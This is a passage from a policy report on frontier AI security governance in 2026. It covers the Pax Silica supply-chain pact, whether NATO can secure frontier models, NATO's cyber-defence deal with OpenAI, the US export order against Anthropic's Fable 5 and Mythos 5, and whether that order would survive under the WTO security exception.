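Only the last is plainly about security, though the hubs could involve it too. Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) also describes the five groups as proposals. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* goes further, reporting that the groups will protect critical technologies and infrastructure and that a central aim is to stop sensitive knowledge from leaking. Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general who heads Israel's national AI directorate, said Israel would contribute its experience in defence and cyber operations.

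The signatories promise to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own law. The text contains no deadline, budget, penalty or procedure for settling disputes, and the pact is nothing like an alliance. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies reaching advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Unlike the pact, that rule has legal force, and the US issued it under its own powers.

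Only two of the ten signatories, the United States and the United Kingdom, are in NATO. If the working group on AI security became important, the other 30 allies, including the Netherlands, would have no seat in it. The exclusion may not be deliberate. The signatories are the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India, which all joined before the European Union or any of its members, and they signed at a "Founders Retreat". It is unclear from the text whether later members can join the groups.

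Secrecy will be a problem for the group even if it adds no members. The United States, Britain and Australia already share intelligence through Five Eyes, but they have no comparable arrangement that covers all of the other seven. Israel and Qatar can agree to protect chip shipments without telling each other much, but to have a useful discussion of weaknesses in power grids or data centres, each would have to trust the other with information that could help an attacker. The mixed membership that Helberg praised in February suits an economic forum better than a body that handles such information.

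Some allies might still welcome a security role for Pax Silica. Ariga argued in March that middle powers could use their control over chips and equipment to obtain safeguards for military AI. Members would agree on requirements for testing, auditing and reporting incidents, and only suppliers that met them could take part in joint projects or use shared computing power. South Korea and the Netherlands, which started the REAIM summits, would be natural sponsors. The November text gives this plan little support so far. It concerns threats to the members' technology and infrastructure and contains no standards for how their own armed forces use AI. The Netherlands did not sign it, so South Korea would have to argue for the plan without its usual partner.

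### Small clubs and broad membership

The main argument for a small club is that governments can talk more freely. When Pax Silica had only seven signatories, Durante, of the National University of Singapore, told Fortune (2025) that a small founding group would make early coordination on sensitive issues easier, with an outer ring of countries contributing without full membership.

The number of pairs of governments in a group grows faster than its membership. A group of n governments contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so ten signatories make 45 pairs and 25 make 300. NATO and the EU have 36 member states between them, or 630 pairs, and hostility between Turkey and Cyprus has been enough to restrict formal exchange for everyone. A bad relationship has this effect only where decisions need consensus or all members must see the same documents, which is usually the case in bodies that handle secrets.

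Technology can also leak through each new member. Norway's small licensing office was one weak point in the Toshiba–Kongsberg case. A country can be a valuable supplier of minerals and still lack the staff to investigate a suspicious shipment of chips.

The argument for broad membership is that small clubs leave out countries they need. The Atlantic Council analysis warned that Australia and India could not supply all the minerals Pax Silica's members needed. Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan have since joined, which partly answers the objection, although the analysis also recommended that the club pay for processing minerals where they are mined. Panama joined in the same week, and Helberg announced a system for speeding pre-approved AI goods through the country. The system cannot work without Panama, but it does not require giving Panamanian officials intelligence about Chinese hackers.

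Exclusion also causes diplomatic problems. Tseng reports that Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, responded to the San Francisco Declaration by objecting to "exclusive groupings". China would probably have objected to any American-led club, so her statement is weak evidence that this one is too narrow. The complaint may have more influence on countries in neither side's group that must decide where to buy models and chips.

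The United States has in practice built several groups. Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, and 25 signatories had accepted the original declaration by August. ITIF counts 35 countries behind a separate statement on AI opportunity, which MLex describes as favouring growth over strict regulation. This is a sensible way to match members to tasks, provided each group includes the governments its work depends on. The smallest group lacks Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the five governments that matter most for chips.

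A club of those five could be small enough to keep secrets and would control far more of the supply than NATO does. Taiwan's disputed status would make the club hard to found as a treaty organisation. The Dutch government, whose approval matters most for ASML's machines, would also be hard to recruit, because the EU joined Pax Silica expecting to keep export controls out of it.

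## Whether a defence alliance could handle frontier AI security

NATO is equipped for only some of the work of securing frontier AI, because different parts of that work need different powers and different people. It is still an obvious candidate, because its treaty commits members to defend each other and it has for decades had secure networks, a staff and enough trust among members to share secrets. A new club of chip-producing governments would have to build all three.

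### Six tasks

Ho and colleagues divide the international governance of advanced AI into eight functions, such as safety research, setting standards and controlling inputs like chips. Their list, which they do not claim is complete, leaves out warning governments of an attack and responding to one, both of which alliances ordinarily do. The table adds those two functions and covers only security work.

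| Task | Authority needed | Staff and money needed | Information needed | Does NATO have them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Power to set security rules for private companies and inspect them | Security engineers and vetting officers; expensive secure sites | How each company stores its models; who is trying to steal them | Some of the information, but no authority |
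| Testing models before release | A right to examine unreleased models, by law or by agreement | AI researchers and weapons specialists; computing power | The model itself; secret knowledge of what would make it dangerous | Mostly not |
| Giving defenders access | Consent of the developer and, in practice, of the US government | Cyber defenders; fees for heavy use | Which systems most need protection | Yes, for its own networks, while the consent lasts |
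| Warning of incidents | Power to require reports, or enough trust that people volunteer them | A watch centre that never closes; modest funds | Prompt reports from companies and governments | It has the channels, but companies have no duty to report to it |
| Sharing intelligence on rivals | Each government's permission to pass on its secrets | Analysts who understand AI; modest funds | Intercepts, human sources, records of chip sales | Only what members choose to contribute |
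| Responding jointly to an attack | A mandate for collective defence | Armed forces and cyber units; large national budgets | Evidence of who attacked | Yes, though most of the evidence comes from members |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but it would need the fourth or fifth to protect against a determined foreign state. No company had reached the third level when Belfield wrote. The top two levels could require intrusive background checks, windowless offices and a ban on personal phones, and Belfield doubts that companies would accept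 these measures unless their government required them of competitors too. NATO has long experience of such rules in its own buildings, but it cannot impose them on AI companies.

Testing a frontier model before release requires access to it and evaluators who know enough about real intrusions or weapons to recognise dangerous help. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours during a government test. Only a few countries, including the UK, could evaluate it at first, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*. NATO would have to compete for evaluators with AI companies that pay far more. The NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks, has about 4,500 staff and 300 unfilled technology jobs, according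 to ECO's *Agência digital da NATO subiu despesa com tecnologia em 30%* (2026).

Warnings have to travel faster than they used to. UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China* cites a NATO official who said that years could once pass between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack that used it, and that AI could cut this to hours or even minutes. NATO has secure channels for urgent messages, but a frontier developer's employees will often be the first to notice that something has gone wrong with its model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, but they have no similar duty to NATO.

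NATO also depends on its members for intelligence. Dylan Browne, the head of NCIA, told reporters in December 2026 that the alliance needs them to share what they see happening and how they interpret it. In June 2025 Pierre Vandier, one of NATO's top commanders, called on Britain to contribute more. The Los Angeles Times' *Wary of Washington, Europe frets it will be left behind* took this as an acknowledgment that the United States, preoccupied with China, might leave its allies behind. Max Bergmann of CSIS told the newspaper that Americans want to win an AI race, while Europeans mainly want to deter Russia. That difference matters because China is the main rival in frontier AI. The United States probably knows the most about Chinese models, and it can discuss them in smaller groups than NATO.

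NATO is best suited to joint response. Article 5 of its treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, has said that a serious cyberattack could be grounds for invoking it, according to Європейська правда's *У НАТО кажуть, що серйозна кібератака може стати приводом для застосування статті* (2026). He named Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as the main state threats and said that some private attackers act for governments while others act alone. Telling them apart may be the hardest part of a response. Members do practise together, though, and about 1,300 people from 29 NATO countries and from partners such as Ukraine took part in the Cyber Coalition exercise in 2026, UNN reports.

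### What NATO does with AI now

NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. It contains six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability (people must be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off) and the reduction of bias. These principles concern how allied forces use AI, and they don't make anyone responsible for protecting a frontier model from theft or checking it before release.

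The principles do not bind members, and support for them has weakened. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, says European governments assumed that the American weapons they bought would continue to comply with the principles. It argues that the second Trump administration has since cast aside many of the concerns behind the strategy, citing National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which calls for the American armed forces to adopt frontier AI faster and for the protection of models from Chinese influence. European allies could easily share the second aim, so members may still agree on protecting models from theft even if they disagree about how soldiers should use AI.

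NATO's accelerator, DIANA, brings together universities, firms, governments and armed forces to help start-ups develop technologies such as sensors for gathering intelligence, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Overseas Conflicts Spur NATO Tech Transitions*. The separate NATO Innovation Fund invests €1 billion from 24 allies in start-ups. That sum is useful to a sensor company but very small for frontier AI, where Belfield expected the largest computing clusters of 2030 to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

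The alliance's best-known AI purchase is Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that combines battlefield data for commanders. NATO bought a version for its operational headquarters in 2025. The Los Angeles Times reported that the agreement took six months, which is quick for an agency whose purchases normally take 12 to 18. Browne wants to use AI tools to cut the usual time to a few weeks because, he said, what a buyer wanted 18 months ago is no longer the best product available. NATO can buy AI quickly when commanders want it, as it did with Maven, but such a purchase gives the alliance no say over how the supplier develops or protects its technology.

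### Why leaders barely discussed AI in Ankara

Before NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, an official told Politico that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber only briefly, The Next Web reported. The leaders could have used the summit to give the alliance a larger role in AI security. The programme included emerging technologies, and European governments and EU institutions had been demanding access to models like Anthropic's strongest. US export controls had shut down those Anthropic models for 18 days, until Washington lifted the controls a week before the summit.

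The main reason, according to Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's work on cyber policy, is that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus. She expected them to discuss AI informally instead. The United States decides who gets access to frontier models, and most other members are asking for it. A formal debate would probably have forced the United States to defend its controls in front of the other 31 governments, or forced those governments to accept the controls in writing.

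Other explanations also fit. The State Department's cyber bureau was being reorganised and planned to send nobody. European allies and Canada also wanted a smooth summit with President Trump, according to a July commentary from ICDS (2026), and a quarrel over AI would have put that at risk. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access.

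The ICDS commentary predicts no summit in 2027. Ministers will still meet and could discuss the subject, but leaders may not have another formal chance to settle it until 2028.

### The agreement with OpenAI

Four months after Ankara, NATO's cyber defenders had access to frontier models anyway. On 17 November, during a NATO technology conference in Izmir, OpenAI announced that it was working with NCIA to give the alliance's core institutions access to advanced cybersecurity models. The access comes through Daybreak, a programme that lets approved defenders review software, investigate suspicious activity, confirm suspected flaws and test fixes.

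According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in this work. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. OpenAI counts both the text the model reads and the text it writes, and "up to" suggests that 300 billion was the total for the busiest month. An automated tool may read the same file many times while looking for a flaw, so the figure is evidence of heavy use, but it doesn't measure how many flaws NATO has fixed.

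Browne gave a similar figure two weeks later, at an Amazon Web Services conference in Las Vegas. He said NCIA was using more than 10 billion tokens a day, or about 300 billion a month, to test its defences and find vulnerabilities. But he said this involved work with several AI companies, while OpenAI's figure appears to cover its own models. OpenAI may supply nearly all of the total, or the two statements may describe the same total differently.

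Zorz (2026) reports a more useful measure of quality in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*. Maintainers, the people responsible for a piece of software, confirmed 95% of the AI-flagged issues they had assessed. This rate is high, but the issues nobody has assessed might prove less reliable.

NATO is also learning to use AI agents in cyber operations. The 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, organised by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, included a new course in which participants built and tested agents with Daybreak, according to Yeni Şafak. Browne said in OpenAI's announcement that NATO would study its token use to control costs and compare competing products. OpenAI's relationship with NATO has deepened quickly. In March the company was considering AI only for NATO's unclassified networks, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights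 on NATO*.

The agreement covers only NATO's own institutions, so it does not give members' hospitals or power companies access to OpenAI's tools. OpenAI works separately with the EU's cybersecurity agency and several national ones, as The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity* notes, so a government does not need NATO to obtain the tools.

NATO officials discussed the risks of relying on private suppliers the next day. NATO held its annual Cyber Defence Conference with companies from the industry in Brussels on 18 November (NATO, 2026). The Brussels Times (2026) reported that NATO increasingly relies on commercial and other civilian networks, which armed forces do not control, to send orders, move troops and keep operations going. Ellermann-Kingombe wanted exercises to cover which users get priority in a crisis and how suppliers would provide extra help.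 He also said that NATO must be able to withstand the disruption of its AI tools.

Anthropic's customers had already suffered such a disruption that summer. If a ban on foreign nationals like the one in June covered Daybreak, it would lock out most of NCIA's multinational staff unless Washington made an exception. A cyberattack could also interrupt the service, but the supplier and NATO would then both be trying to restore it.

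### The case for NATO and the objections

NATO's secure networks give it an advantage over newer bodies such as Pax Silica, whose members have no common system for exchanging secrets. NATO's main office network handles information up to NATO Restricted, the lowest grade of classified material. About 80% of the agency's administrative and operational work takes place at that level, Browne said. In September AWS became the first cloud company with services approved for all members to use for such material. Advice on fixing a software flaw could often be shared at this level. A report on how a foreign intelligence service plans to steal a model would need a much higher classification, and fewer people could read it.

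Money is a second advantage, provided the alliance's job is defence and not building models. ECO, whose reporter travelled to Las Vegas at AWS's expense, reports that NCIA spends more than $2 billion a year on technology after a 30% increase. DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026) report in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* that NATO's annual spending on cyber defence has grown tenfold, and UNN reports that it rose from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. That can pay for a watch centre and a great many tokens, but not for a frontier computing cluster. The low end of Belfield's estimate for one cluster in 2030 is $100 billion, which equals nearly fifty years of NCIA's current technology spending.

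Members have promised much more through their national budgets. The Record reported that in 2025 they agreed to raise defence spending to 5% of GDP within a decade, including 1.5 percentage points for indirect defence such as cybersecurity. But energy, supply chains and transport also count towards the 1.5 points, and each government decides how to spend its share.

NATO offers collective defence, which a testing institute or an economic club cannot. An attacker who uses AI to shut down a member's power grid has to consider how 32 countries might respond. But Article 5 lets each ally choose what help to give, and it applies to armed attacks. Governments have long treated spying as less serious than an armed attack. If a rival secretly copied the weights of the best American model, the loss might matter more to the alliance than a damaged power grid, yet Article 5 would almost certainly not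 apply.

Critics of a larger NATO role can point to Ankara as evidence that 32 governments, each with a veto, are too slow and too cautious for AI. Events in the following months suggest that the critics are only partly right. NCIA did not need a summit agreement to start using Daybreak, and technicians can share a fix without a vote by ambassadors. Members can also agree in advance on who may act in an emergency, which is partly what exercises are for. The critics are right about decisions that divide the members, such as whether to blame China publicly for a theft, although any ally can still act alone or with a few others.

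The objection that allies would depend on American permission is harder to answer. The United States can decide which allies use the strongest models, and a NATO committee could not overrule it. Defenders of the alliance can reply that every other forum has the same problem, and that NATO at least lets allies press for access every week. A State Department spokesperson said before the summit that every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", which suggests that the United States wants allied forces to have good tools, but on its own terms.

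Allies also have some leverage. Belfield argues that they could withhold chips, talent and energy from an American project and put them into their own joint project. He considers this very much a second-best option, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for protection from China. The threat is even weaker for NATO, because those three are not members and the EU makes trade policy for most of the European allies. ICDS recommends that European allies build their own AI industry so that they can use advanced models without the United States. A defence partnership between the German company Helsing and the French developer Mistral is one early attempt. If it works, it will reduce their dependence on the United States, but this will take years.

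NATO has no power to regulate companies, which rules out some tasks altogether. As a customer, it can write security conditions into its contracts, and Browne's plan to compare products gives suppliers a reason to consider them. But the conditions would cover only the service that NATO buys, and a company that disliked them could turn down the contract. Members could instead agree on a common standard for protecting model weights and enforce it through national law. Since most frontier developers in the alliance are American, that would largely amount to asking the United States to regulate its own companies. The United States could do so without NATO, though an allied standard might make regulation easier to justify to companies worried about foreign competitors.

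The last objection is that an alliance role could alarm rivals and speed up an arms race. Belfield's discussion of an allied AI project offers a reply. A rival's worst fear is that one leader might secretly decide on a surprise attack using advanced AI, and such a plan is harder to hide when several governments and companies have to go along with it. The allies could also show a rival risk assessments edited to remove technical secrets. This reasoning is plausible, but it depends on rivals believing that allies can restrain Washington. In Belfield's design, the United States would make the final decisions, though allies could complain or leave.

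How much the objection matters depends on the task. Russia and China have little reason to feel threatened when NATO repairs its own software, but they would have much more if it inspected data centres or decided which models were safe. China would hardly submit to inspectors from a military alliance it does not belong to. Secrecy could make matters worse. Belfield notes that during the Cold War it contributed to American fears of falling behind in bombers and missiles, which encouraged more arms building.

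### Other bodies that could do the work

The network of national AI safety institutes, some of which now have "security" in their names, is better suited to testing. Belfield lists its founders as the EU's AI Office and ten countries, including six NATO members as well as Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The institutes employ people who evaluate models, and they can publish methods that other countries adopt. The AI Office has legal powers over companies, but most of the others rely on developers to cooperate. An institute that found a dangerous capability could warn NATO through its own government, so the network and NATO would not need the same members or a treaty between them. But the institute would need staff with security clearances and a government willing to pass the warning on.

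Belfield writes that the United States shares sensitive military information with its NATO and AUKUS partners, and even more sensitive intelligence with Five Eyes. In 2026, Five Eyes issued what The Next Web calls a rare warning about AI cyber threats. Because it has only five members, it can discuss Chinese models more freely than NATO can. However, it has no mutual defence clause and no authority over companies.

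AUKUS is a 2021 partnership between Australia, the UK and the US. It will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and a second strand covers joint work on advanced technologies, including AI. All three members already belong to Five Eyes, so AUKUS adds little to their intelligence sharing. It could be more useful for protecting model weights, because most of the West's leading developers are in the United States and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A security standard that only those two governments enforced would cover most of the models that attackers would want to steal, though not those of France's Mistral. AUKUS is also designed for sharing restricted technology, and in 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with the other two members from licensing. The members have not yet used AUKUS to set rules for AI companies.

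Belfield would divide the work among four institutions, none of which is NATO:

- National rules would require developers to notify their government before very large training runs, assess the risks, secure the model and eventually obtain approval. The threshold would start at 10²⁶ computing operations and rise over time.
- An international agency modelled on the IAEA would harmonise those rules and check that countries enforce them. It would also promote research and share benefits.
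- A chip agreement would bar exports of the most advanced chips to countries whose rules the agency had not certified.
- A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would train frontier models at secure sites.

This plan gives an allied group the job of building frontier AI and leaves inspection to a separate body that rivals could join, so a military alliance would not be inspecting its opponents. But the plan does not separate security from economics, because access to chips is the main reward for taking part in each of the four institutions. This is issue linkage, since a country that failed to control dangerous training would lose access to chips its economy needs.

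The partnership would include Japan, South Korea and Taiwan alongside some European NATO members, because an allied project needs their chips. Belfield models it on the US-led F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that paid more received more technology and earlier access. The AI clusters would be in the United States, under American guard. Belfield ranks this arrangement above both a private project and a purely American one on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy. He ranks it second to the purely American project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he acknowledges that the F-35 became notorious for delays and rising costs.

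The plan assumes that AI progress will keep depending on enormous quantities of chips. If developers could train strong models with much less computing power, or across many small sites, inspectors would have less to find and a chip ban would hurt less. The plan's basis in US regulation has also weakened since 2024. Belfield built on an executive order that required companies to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the early-access scheme of June 2026 is voluntary. An international agency would therefore have few binding federal rules to certify in the country with the most frontier developers. Under the plan's test, the United States might not qualify to import the advanced chips that Taiwan makes for American companies.

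## Controls on models and chips, where security and trade rules meet

Belfield's plan relies on export controls for chips. In June 2026 the United States also applied export controls to two AI models that Anthropic had just released. Refusing an export licence for security reasons also affects trade, because one firm loses a customer and another loses a supplier.

### List, licence and end user

Like CoCom's embargo, a modern export control usually starts with a list of products, which might describe chips by their processing power. A listed product may need a licence, depending on where it is going. The exporter then tells officials what the product is for and who will use it (the end user). Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions such as a ban on resale. They can also name buyers that nobody may supply without permission.

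In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs this system for dual-use goods. Revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the US government can also control goods that a foreign company makes abroad using American technology or software. The Biden administration reportedly proposed using this rule against the Netherlands unless the Dutch tightened their own controls on exports to China, according to *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, a paper by Calcara and Meyers (2026) for the Brussels think tank CERRE.

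Allies often suspect a commercial motive behind such pressure. While the Dutch government applied strict controls to ASML, Washington regularly granted export licences to some American makers of chipmaking equipment. Some European policymakers concluded that the controls were protecting ASML's competitors. American officials could reply that the Dutch controls looked weak, because China's share of ASML's revenue had been rising. The American licences and ASML's rising China share are both consistent with either a sincere security policy or a protectionist one.

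### Chip controls with several purposes

The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the AI diffusion rule, divided the world into three groups. Close allies faced few restrictions, rivals such as China faced strict controls or refusal, and all other countries needed licences and had limits on how many advanced chips they could buy. The rule put Greece, Portugal, Poland, Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania under stricter licensing than other EU countries. All six belong to NATO, so the US evidently did not consider alliance membership enough to trust a country with chips. EU leaders also feared that the rule would undermine the single market, in which a company in Germany should be free to send chips to Poland.

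The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025 because it considered the restrictions bad for American industry. Its policy on chip sales to China has changed several times. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to be weak enough to export legally. By July it had allowed them again, reportedly in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200 for a 25% fee. The H200 has about six times the H20's processing performance by the measure used in American export rules.

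Calcara and Meyers find three purposes in these decisions: keeping technology from rivals, preserving the American lead in industry, and gaining concessions in negotiations. These purposes conflict, since a fee paid by the seller does not make a chip less useful to an army. Supporters of looser controls argue that sales keep China dependent on American technology and give American firms money for research. China has weakened the argument about dependence by telling large companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips. Calcara and Meyers think it is impossible to know how China's industry would have developed without the controls, which slowed its access to equipment but also gave it a reason to make its own.

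The US government is meanwhile promoting the same products abroad. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis from a Berlin think tank, notes that a federal programme to export American AI now exists alongside "somewhat erratic" controls on chips and models. A European company that builds its business on American AI has to consider both what the programme offers and the chance of losing access later.

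### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only Project Glasswing participants could use it. Anthropic had started Glasswing in April so that selected organisations could find and fix flaws in important software. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that more than forty organisations took part at first, including Amazon, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and that they could use the model only for defence.

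Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, after officials learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The directive barred access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans lost access too, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

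A chip exporter has a delivery address and usually a contract with a known buyer, while an AI company may have little more than a user's email address and payment card, which don't prove citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. Such checks would make a future order less disruptive for Americans but would also make it easier for Washington to exclude only foreigners.

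Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The company later reported that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could reproduce the results that had worried officials. Anthropic was testing its own product, but if its findings are right, the order withdrew two models while others with the same capability stayed on sale.

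### From the G7 dinner to the lifting of the order

The order dominated conversations about AI at the G7 summit, which opened in Évian three days later. At the first dinner, representatives of several countries discussed wider access to the models with US officials, chiefly the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Diplomats described a plan for trusted partner access, which would let selected foreign partners use otherwise restricted models. One diplomat told Reuters that these partners could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

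That choice would have decided much of the scheme's value. If Washington approved whole countries, each government could presumably decide which hospitals and power companies most needed the models, whereas approving companies one at a time would let Washington make that decision for its allies. The leaders did not settle the matter in Évian. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that their joint statement of 17 June asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier models on financial stability, productivity and jobs.

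Anthropic was negotiating separately with the Commerce Department. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that Lutnick wrote to the company on 26 June that the talks had brought "significant progress" and that it could again offer Mythos 5 to selected organisations. Anthropic describes these organisations as American. Four days later, the department dropped its licence requirement for both models after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

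Anthropic published commitments to let government evaluators test important new models and their safeguards before release, tell officials quickly about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. All four give the US government a closer view of Anthropic's work, but they don't give allied governments advance notice if Washington orders another shutdown.

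Another shutdown is possible because the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan republished. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

### What allies could use afterwards

The US government lifted its controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but only Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when Glasswing's foreign participants, and some of its American ones, could use Mythos 5 again. The government therefore kept some influence over foreign access after the legal order had ended, through an arrangement with no published conditions and no licence decision to appeal.

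Accounts differ on whether the EU had access to Mythos by then. Techzine reported around the start of June that Anthropic was giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* dates an agreement to early June, and The Next Web included the EU in that month's expansion of Glasswing. But on 1 June the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcomed only "potential future access", and the two sides had yet to agree on terms, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos*. On 1 July he said that the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic and that the Commission had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

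Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had been granted access to Mythos and was "testing it now". ENISA therefore had an offer in June but no working access until about September. Some of the confusion may come from the word "EU", because companies in EU countries could have joined Glasswing before the EU's own agency did.

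The American order explains only part of the delay. Anthropic made its offer in late May, and months of argument followed over what kind of access ENISA would get. Info.sk reported that one open question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. The order complicated the talks, but they were already unfinished when it took effect and continued after it ended.

ENISA's access was also incomplete because it excluded the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested the first Mythos soon after its launch, did not get version 5.1 either, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. By September ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Having two suppliers gives the agency some protection if one withdraws a model, but both are subject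 to the same American controls.

### The trusted partner scheme and the EU–US dialogue by December

Neither the G7 nor the US government appears to have announced a trusted partner scheme by December 2026. Allies instead gained access case by case. ENISA negotiated with Anthropic, and NATO's technology agency made its own arrangement with OpenAI.

Britain's experience shows that access to American models before release can be uncertain even for a close intelligence partner. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the AI Security Institute new models before release, then withdrew the request in October. The report rests on one newspaper's account, and the White House did not immediately comment. If it is right, officials were able to interrupt and restart safety testing just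 by making and withdrawing a request.

The EU also sought a regular technology dialogue with Washington. In late June the United States proposed a one-page declaration on an AI partnership. It covered regulation favourable to innovation, research and exports, and investment, according to 李 in *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全*. Some member states worried that it would mainly help the United States promote its own AI products. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the EU had recently held talks in Washington about the restrictions on Anthropic's models.

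On 1 July an EU delegation was still in the United States working out what the dialogue would cover, how often it would meet and how senior the participants would be. Both sides expected to include frontier models, chip supplies and cybersecurity. Regnier ruled out negotiating over EU legislation. Neither side appears to have announced a first meeting by December. The two governments did discuss chip controls on 30 November, but at a meeting of EU trade ministers, which the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined by video.

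### Would the order survive at the WTO?

If a country went to the WTO to challenge an order that cuts off foreign customers, the applicable rules would depend on whether the order restricted goods or services. Chips are goods, so GATT applies. Using a model on Anthropic's servers from another country is probably a computer service, which would fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The classification is less clear if a developer lets customers download the model, because WTO members have never agreed how to classify products delivered electronically.

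The difference matters because GATT bans most export restrictions other than taxes and charges, but GATS has no equivalent ban. GATS mainly protects foreign services and the foreign firms that supply them. The June order restricted an American supplier and harmed its foreign customers, so an allied government would have struggled to identify a rule the United States had broken.

If it found one, the United States could rely on the security exception. GATT's version, Article XXI, lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including trade in arms, supplies for armed forces, and action taken in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". GATS has a very similar exception. For decades governments disagreed on whether a country could decide for itself that the exception applied, and no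 panel ruled on the question until 2019.

The first ruling concerned Russia, which had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its decision, and the United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the exception was self-judging. The panel held that judges could decide whether an emergency existed, and defined one as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. It said that ordinary political or economic disputes did not qualify.

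Once the panel had found an emergency, it left Russia largely free to decide what its security required. A government had only to act in good faith, explain the interest at stake and take measures that had some plausible connection with the emergency. Russia, which was in conflict with Ukraine, met this test easily and won the case.

WTO panels took a similar approach in December 2022, when they ruled against the United States in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The United States had imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium in 2018, arguing that cheap imports threatened industries its defence depended on. The panels held that excess steelmaking capacity around the world was not a grave enough emergency to justify the tariffs. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed in January 2023. It had blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which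 had lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019, so the appeal kept the rulings from becoming binding.

The June order could plausibly pass the Russian test. The United States could cite its war with Iran or its tension with China, either of which looks more like an emergency than a steel glut does. It would then have to explain why it had excluded a Danish hospital or a Japanese bank. It could answer that hackers working for a hostile state often hide behind accounts in friendly countries. But they can hide behind American accounts too, and the order left Americans free to use the models. A panel looking only for a plausible connection might still accept the answer, but the government would have to give more reasons than it put in its letter to Anthropic.

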